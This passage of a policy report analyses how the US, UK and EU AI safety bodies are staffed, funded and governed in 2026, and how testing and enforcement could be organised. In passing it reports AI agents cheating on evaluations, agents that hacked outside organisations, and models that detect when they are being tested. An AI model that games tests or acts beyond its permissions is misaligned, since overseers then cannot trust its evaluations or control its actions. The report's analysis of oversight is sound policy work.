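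Arvind Raman became the centre's acting director three weeks after he was sworn in as head of NIST. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that Commerce expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks", but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader. Raman can hardly spend much time recruiting engineers for the centre or negotiating access to models while he also runs NIST. Good candidates may hesitate to join without knowing who the next director will be.

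### The halt in published reports

In early June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials who gave the instruction. It says the halt was to last until the administration had implemented the new executive order.

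Members of Congress objected quickly. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology policy director. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role in cyber testing but asked them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He said its reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses and researchers avoid unsafe Chinese models.

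Some publication continued. The centre and the UK institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities in late July, and NIST released the centre's draft guidance on uplift studies in November. ABC News's statement that month that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The halt seems to have mainly affected the centre's reports on individual models.

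Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly no longer covered propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). The Action Plan had specifically asked the centre to study these subjects and publish the results "as appropriate", and the centre's September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek and American models had included political censorship. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the halt, the departures of both directors and the removal of a web page about testing agreements.

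In May, Commerce took down a page describing the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. Removing the page didn't necessarily end the agreements, but outsiders could no longer easily read the department's own description of them.

### Senior staff and the White House

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce. An unnamed senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Burns lost his job. In June Budd addressed his letter to Kratsios and Cairncross and only copied Lutnick,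 which fits this account.

An unnamed White House official explained the move by saying that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

The Associated Press added in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. ABC News, which carried the story, says the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two reports broadly support each other, but neither names the three officials or shows that they have moved.

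### How much breadth explains

The administration's instruction, if the press accounts of it are right, can explain why the centre's reports stopped in June 2026, but wider duties or a smaller budget cannot. In the second half of 2025 the centre had both lists of tasks and a budget of about $10 million, and it still published its comparison of DeepSeek with American models and its study of cheating agents. By June 2026 the loan had given it slightly more money, and the executive order had given it no new task by name. Burns's departure was also a political decision, according to the Post, and a narrower mandate would not have prevented it.

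Overstretch better explains how little testing the centre could do. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, three of their 2026 models, list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the centre. The comparison is only suggestive, because the centre may have found weaknesses that the companies kept private, especially in classified tests. But the difference is hard to attribute to breadth, since the UK institute also has a wide mandate, and it has nearly six times the centre's money.

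The administration could have closed the gap by cutting tasks instead. The Institute for Progress put the cost of the Action Plan's tasks at $84 million a year. On that figure, the centre would have had to drop more than four-fifths of the work to fit its $15 million budget. The plan could at least have left the hackathon and the foreign intelligence work entirely to the centre's partners. Lack of money was probably the larger cause of the thin testing, and the additional duties made it worse.

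The centre's lack of a founding statute also means that no law obliges anyone in government to consult it or use its results. But the missing statute can't by itself explain the American turmoil. Britain's institute seems to have no statute either, and it kept publishing its cyber results after ministers moved it to another department.

In 2026 the administration decided to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved, and that his staff seem to have run tests days before the withdrawal. Their work apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. With a hundred more testers, the centre could have produced better evidence, but the decision-makers would still have been free to ignore it.

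### The case for being close to the White House

ABC News reports that some people think bringing the centre's staff closer to the President could give it more prominence and perhaps more funding. The Mythos episode supports this view. If the White House decides whether to block a model, testers who report to it have a better chance of being heard than testers in a standards agency. Jade Leung's closeness to the Prime Minister seems to have helped the British institute in the same way.

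The effect on funding is less certain. White House officials who rely on the centre could ask for more money in the President's annual budget request, but Congress decides how much the centre gets. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Three people would be about a tenth of a staff of 30, and they would be the most senior. Critics also fear that political officials could alter or mute the findings to suit the tech industry. An administration that is quarrelling with one developer might equally want harsh results about that company's models. In either case, outsiders would find it harder to trust a report, whether favourable or not, and a company might hesitate to lend an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

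Working closely with Kratsios and Cairncross may give the centre less influence than it seems. In September Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's AI efforts. The centre's officials could end up working inside the White House without being closely involved in its decisions on AI.

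By November the move had brought neither a larger budget nor a permanent director, but it was only weeks old. The next budget request will be a better test. It would also be a good sign if the centre resumed publishing full reports on individual models.

### What the House bill would change

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 18 June 2026. Its first sponsors included a Democrat, Valerie Foushee. A week later the House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none.

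The bill would establish the centre in law, keep it inside NIST and rename it yet again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) sets out its duties. The director would have to:

- evaluate and improve defences against threats such as jailbreaks, data leaks and tampering with models;
- arrange voluntary tests, classified or not, for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
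- assess American systems and those of foreign adversaries, and compare their capabilities;
- help NIST write voluntary standards, and find out whether companies follow them.

The committee then expanded the list to include standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and the study of AI that carries out AI research on its own. On the same day it approved six other bills that would give NIST new AI-related work, on subjects from flaw reporting to data centre energy use. NIST's director was about to become the centre's acting head as well.

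They did not add any money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. He admitted that nobody yet knew the right figure. Two people told Transformer that a House rule was also an obstacle, because it stops a new bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million.

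That sum is twice the present appropriation, but only a third more than the centre has this year including its loan. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

The bill would let Commerce appoint as many ordinary employees as it thinks necessary. Commerce could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal rules, at salaries as high as the Vice President's. If each expert cost $350,000 a year with benefits, all 15 would cost a little over $5 million, about a quarter of the authorised budget, so the centre could afford more than the bill allows. Obernolte proposed removing the limit on experts but withdrew that amendment too.

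The bill would not have prevented most of the events of 2026. It requires Commerce to appoint a director within three months of passage, but gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The director "may" publish evaluations, so publication would depend on someone the administration can replace. The centre would still have no power to regulate, companies would still decide whether to take part, and the section would expire after five years.

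One clause that could have affected the Mythos decision would give the director the right to join any cross-government process on AI policy that the President's office convenes, and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The centre would then have a route to the White House without moving its senior staff there.

The bill would leave open where the centre belongs, and it permits Commerce to study moving the centre out of NIST to another part of the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have also considered moving it to the Energy, War or State departments, partly because Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing for danger.

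Congress considered two similar bills in 2024. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, compares them.

| | House bill, 2024 | Senate bill, 2024 | House bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the body | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Special appointments | 15, until 2029 | 30, until 2035 | 15 |
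| Money | $10 million for 2025 | No sum | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 |
| Expiry | After 6 years | Testbed programme after 7 years | After 5 years |

Both 2024 bills gave the centre duties that put more weight than today's on the reliability and safety of AI in general, and the Senate bill added tools for detecting AI-made content. The Future of Life Institute thought even 30 special appointments would be far too few by 2035. The House committee kept the lower figure of 15 in 2026, although by then the centre had far more to do.

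The American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records no action on the 2026 bill after the committee's vote on 25 June, and the bill does not appear to have become law since. It will lapse, as the 2024 bills did, if the House and Senate don't both pass it by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends.

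## Whether testing and enforcement belong in one body

The House bill would leave the US centre with no power over AI companies. Other lawmakers want a public body that can demand access to a model, inspect how its developer contains it, fine the developer or stop a release. The European Union already has such a body. Enforcement is the largest duty anyone now proposes for an institute or its host, and it requires staff whom most institutes don't have.

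A combined body, like the EU's AI Office, both tests models and enforces the law. In a separated design, an institute tests and advises, and a regulator decides what to do about the results. Britain would have a separated design if Parliament created an AI regulator and left UK AISI as it is.

### Lawyers, inspectors and testers

Enforcement takes three kinds of staff. Lawyers write demands for information, answer a company's objections and defend the decision if the company appeals. Inspectors interview employees, read logs and check whether a company follows its own safety procedures. Testers find out what a model can do. Institutes already employ testers but would have to hire most of the lawyers and inspectors.

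A separate regulator would also need some technical staff to judge whether a test result is strong enough to justify a fine. It could probably manage with the 13 people described earlier for a government that contracts out its testing, but the institute would still need at least 20 testers of its own. The two bodies would need at least 33 people in total, compared with perhaps 20 to 25 in a combined body, where the testers could also advise the lawyers.

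The difference of about ten people would hardly matter in most of government, but it matters here because both bodies would be recruiting from the same few virologists and security researchers. The UK institute already struggles to fill such posts. The regulator could borrow the institute's testers instead, but enforcement would still take up their time.

### The gaps in British law

In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises UK AISI's expertise but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

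Seven of the committee's ten gaps would create regular technical work if Parliament filled them. The table gives an estimate of the work and staff each of the seven would need.

| Gap | Work needed to fill it | Main staff |
|---|---|---|
| No legal power to get access to models | Issuing demands and testing the models | Lawyers, testers |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Repeating or auditing companies' tests | Testers |
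| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Visiting companies and checking their systems | Inspectors |
| No proof of safety required before release | Challenging companies' evidence before a deadline | Testers, inspectors |
| No compulsory incident reports | Sorting reports and investigating serious ones | Inspectors |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Building a case that would survive an appeal | Lawyers, testers |
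| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Testing models before developers publish them for download | Testers |

Closing five of the seven gaps requires testers, so demand for them will rise whichever body gets the powers. The others concern liability, whistleblower protection and the definition of acceptable harm, which are mostly work for ministers and courts.

The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It also suggests giving developers a legal duty to prevent harm, which somebody would have to enforce. Both ideas fit with having a regulator separate from UK AISI, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights has explicitly called for a new, independent one.

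Voluntary access to models can be fragile. In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, which is a long time when a single company can release a model about every 12 days, as Google did that autumn.

A British law might not have prevented this, because an American company would have had to choose between a British legal demand and a request from its own government, which had already blocked two of Anthropic's models that year. But a legal duty would have given the company a reason to refuse the White House, and British ministers could have appealed to the law instead of relying on goodwill.

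### The EU AI Office's first four months

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market.

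The Office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 staff. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may include some of the same people, and neither article says how many are engineers, lawyers or other staff.

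The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the Office held on how qualified and independent these experts should be. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

The EU's AI Office used its powers quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, who represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that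 the Office had been "very cooperative" until August but now expected companies to have done their preparation.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Office had apparently not fined anyone by early December, but four months is a short time for such a case.

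The investigation shows why a combined body can be useful. A lawyer has to work out whether the Act applies to a model that was still in testing, and the answer may depend on what the agents did and what the company knew. An engineer has to reconstruct those facts from the logs. If the lawyer and the engineer belong to one organisation, they can work together from the first day without negotiating over who may see the company's secrets.

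Martino Lena points to another reason for a regulator to have its own researchers. She argues the Office enforces rules whose key terms, including "frontier" and "safe", still depend partly on the companies' own criteria. Companies also decide when they have tested enough, and nobody requires them to disclose this as a decision. She wants a public list of such choices so that outsiders can compare what each company decided. A regulator's own researchers could go further and develop better criteria, if enforcement left them the time.

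### How casework could crowd out research

The Office has to watch for five broad kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and threats to fundamental rights. If 18 of the 36 people in its evaluation unit are testers, the unit could carry out 19 deep tests a year, on the assumptions used in the earlier examples. That would be enough to test three models in all five areas, with four tests left over.

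If two investigations each took three testers full-time, the other 12 could carry out only 13 deep tests, enough to cover two models in all five areas with three tests left over. Reading the replies to the August requests would take another 120 person-weeks, at four person-weeks for each of 30 companies, although lawyers could do much of the reading.

Managers would probably cut back on developing new tests before they cut back on running existing ones. Investigations have legal deadlines, but nobody outside the unit would notice if a new test were six months late. The unit's output might look healthy for a year, until the models became too capable for its tests to measure.

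The Office tries to avoid formal cases where it can. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes its first tool of choice as "technical compliance dialogues", in which staff discuss with companies how they assess and reduce risks. The Office keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. These dialogues probably cost less than investigations, and testers can learn from them, but they still need people who understand the models.

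A law could also reserve a share of a combined body's staff for research, but the body's director would be tempted to break that rule during a serious case, when every engineer would be useful. A separate institute would protect research staffing better, because the regulator would have to ask another organisation for staff.

### What companies will show a tester

Companies may be more open with a tester that can't punish them. Before August 2026, Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The company declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Yet UK AISI had results for a preview version of Mythos in April.

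That contrast is only weak evidence that companies avoid enforcers. UK AISI had worked with Anthropic for years and had a stronger record in cyber testing. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model even though the Commission would soon be able to fine the company. A Commission spokesperson said that once the new powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

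Access required by law can also be less useful than voluntary cooperation. A regulator can demand the deep access that UK AISI requests, but it has to know what to ask for, and a company that fears a fine will have its lawyers check every answer. But a tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism, as METR's researchers admitted after their investigation at OpenAI, while an enforcer has less to lose by being blunt.

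Enforcement could also change how researchers write about their own methods. UK AISI has said that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. A regulator deciding whether to stop a release would still have to reach a decision and defend the test behind it. Its lawyers would not want it to publish a paper like the US centre's, which described how agents had cheated on the centre's own tests, because a company could quote it in an appeal. An institute without enforcement powers can publish such a paper more easily.

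Political pressure is a danger under either design. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes concern about the US centre's independence because its staff have been reporting informally to the White House. That centre can't block anything, and politicians would have more reason to influence a tester that could. With two bodies, the institute could still publish findings that the regulator had been told to ignore, provided ministers let it.

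### What happened at the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has combined testing and enforcement for decades. It has its own vehicle laboratory in Michigan, and a new car model can't go on sale in the United States without an EPA certificate. Manufacturers run most of the emissions tests themselves, and the laboratory repeats a sample of them.

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The EPA's laboratory missed this for years. Researchers at West Virginia University, paid by a nonprofit, found the problem in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road. California's air regulator, which also has a laboratory, then retested the cars. According to the EPA's notice of violation from September 2015, Volkswagen admitted the deception only when it became clear that the two agencies would not approve its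 2016 diesel models.

The agencies got the truth out of the company because they had both a laboratory and the power to refuse a certificate. But a small outside team with no cases to handle had uncovered the cheating, which routine testing had missed. AI testers face a similar problem, since some models can detect when they are being tested. A combined AI body would therefore still need independent researchers outside it.

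The comparison with car emissions is imperfect. American law sets a numerical limit on the nitrogen oxide a car may emit, so a laboratory can show that a car breaks the rule. No such limit exists for how much help a model may give with a pathogen, so an AI enforcer would have to rely far more on its specialists' judgement.

### Experts inside the companies

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent the Prime Minister a four-page letter on 29 November 2026. They reported that companies now use AI to build their next models, and wrote that they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate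 for much more capable systems.

The letter carries more weight because the institute has no enforcement powers to extend. Companies could have dismissed the same letter from a regulator as a bid for more authority. The institute might still gain money or influence from a warning, but its directors were not asking for the power to issue fines.

Burnham responded the next day with four principles for an international agreement, which Byrne reproduces. The third was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check whether developers manage risks properly. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions independent experts but not placing them inside companies, so the government may not have settled on it.

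Under the same announcement, the institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham is offering the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations. This work needs the same senior testers, though none of it is enforcement.

The EU is considering the idea too. On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation". It defines this as giving outside evaluators extended, employee-level access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena.

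Supporters want one body to handle both testing and enforcement because testing a finished model reveals only part of the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI make too little use of confidential information, which auditors in older industries rely on. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's investigation at OpenAI, which relied on the agents' private reasoning, supports the argument for using confidential information.

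The number of people needed depends mainly on how many companies a government includes and how many evaluators it sends to each. The table adds one person for every four placed in a company, to cover leave, training and rotation.

| Companies | 2 evaluators each | 4 evaluators each | 8 evaluators each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 staff | 20 staff | 40 staff |
| 10 | 25 staff | 50 staff | 100 staff |
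| 30 | 75 staff | 150 staff | 300 staff |

Two evaluators could attend safety meetings and read incident records, but they couldn't do much testing. Testing in one domain takes about four people at minimum, and eight would cover two domains. With eight people at each of ten companies, Britain would need 100 evaluators, about as many as the technical staff it says it has. Roughly thirty companies received the Commission's requests, and most of them probably don't need a resident team.

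Shorter visits would cost much less. If evaluators spent three months a year at each company, placing four people at each of ten companies would require about 13 full-time posts instead of 50. The Commission is asking experts whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term. It also asks when a company may redact a report, and whether evaluators should rotate between companies or wait before taking a job at one. Byrne raised redaction with Burnham, citing Anthropic's recent cuts to an evaluator's evidence.

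Embedding also spreads specialists thin. A virologist embedded in one company learns a lot about its models but can't compare them with a competitor's at the same time. An institute with five biologists that placed one in each of five companies would have nobody left to build its next biology test.

Governments would need fewer staff if nonprofits and private firms supplied the evaluators, as the Commission seems to intend. They would still have to check the evaluators' competence and independence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar division for AI used in critical infrastructure, in which UK AISI would help set the requirements and Britain's national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. The institute could contribute its knowledge without its researchers becoming inspectors, though the firms would compete with it for staff.

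### The American proposals

Members of Congress have proposed three major plans for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the closest to Burnham's idea. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas the Commission is looking for independent outsiders. Government evaluators could more easily hold security clearances and report what they learned directly to the regulator, but companies might be more careful about what they said in front of them. At four evaluators for each of four companies, the plan would need 20 people. That is two-thirds of the US centre's staff, which appears to number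 about 30 at most.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, would set no binding federal safety standards, which should mean less casework. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so its regulator would have to test every such model by a deadline. Light tests in cyber, biology and chemistry would take nine person-weeks per model. If developers submitted 60 models a year, twice what Google alone would release at its autumn pace, and testers spent half their time building new tasks, the regulator would need about 25 full-time testers for light tests. It would need about 164 for deep tests in the same three domains.

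Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Commerce would be a natural place for a combined body because it already hosts the US centre. Placing the regulator there would let it share specialists with the centre while the two make decisions separately. But some lawmakers have considered moving the centre out of Commerce, which has struggled to keep a director there. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which would give the department time to hire. But the length of tasks AI models can complete will grow 32-fold in that time if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months.
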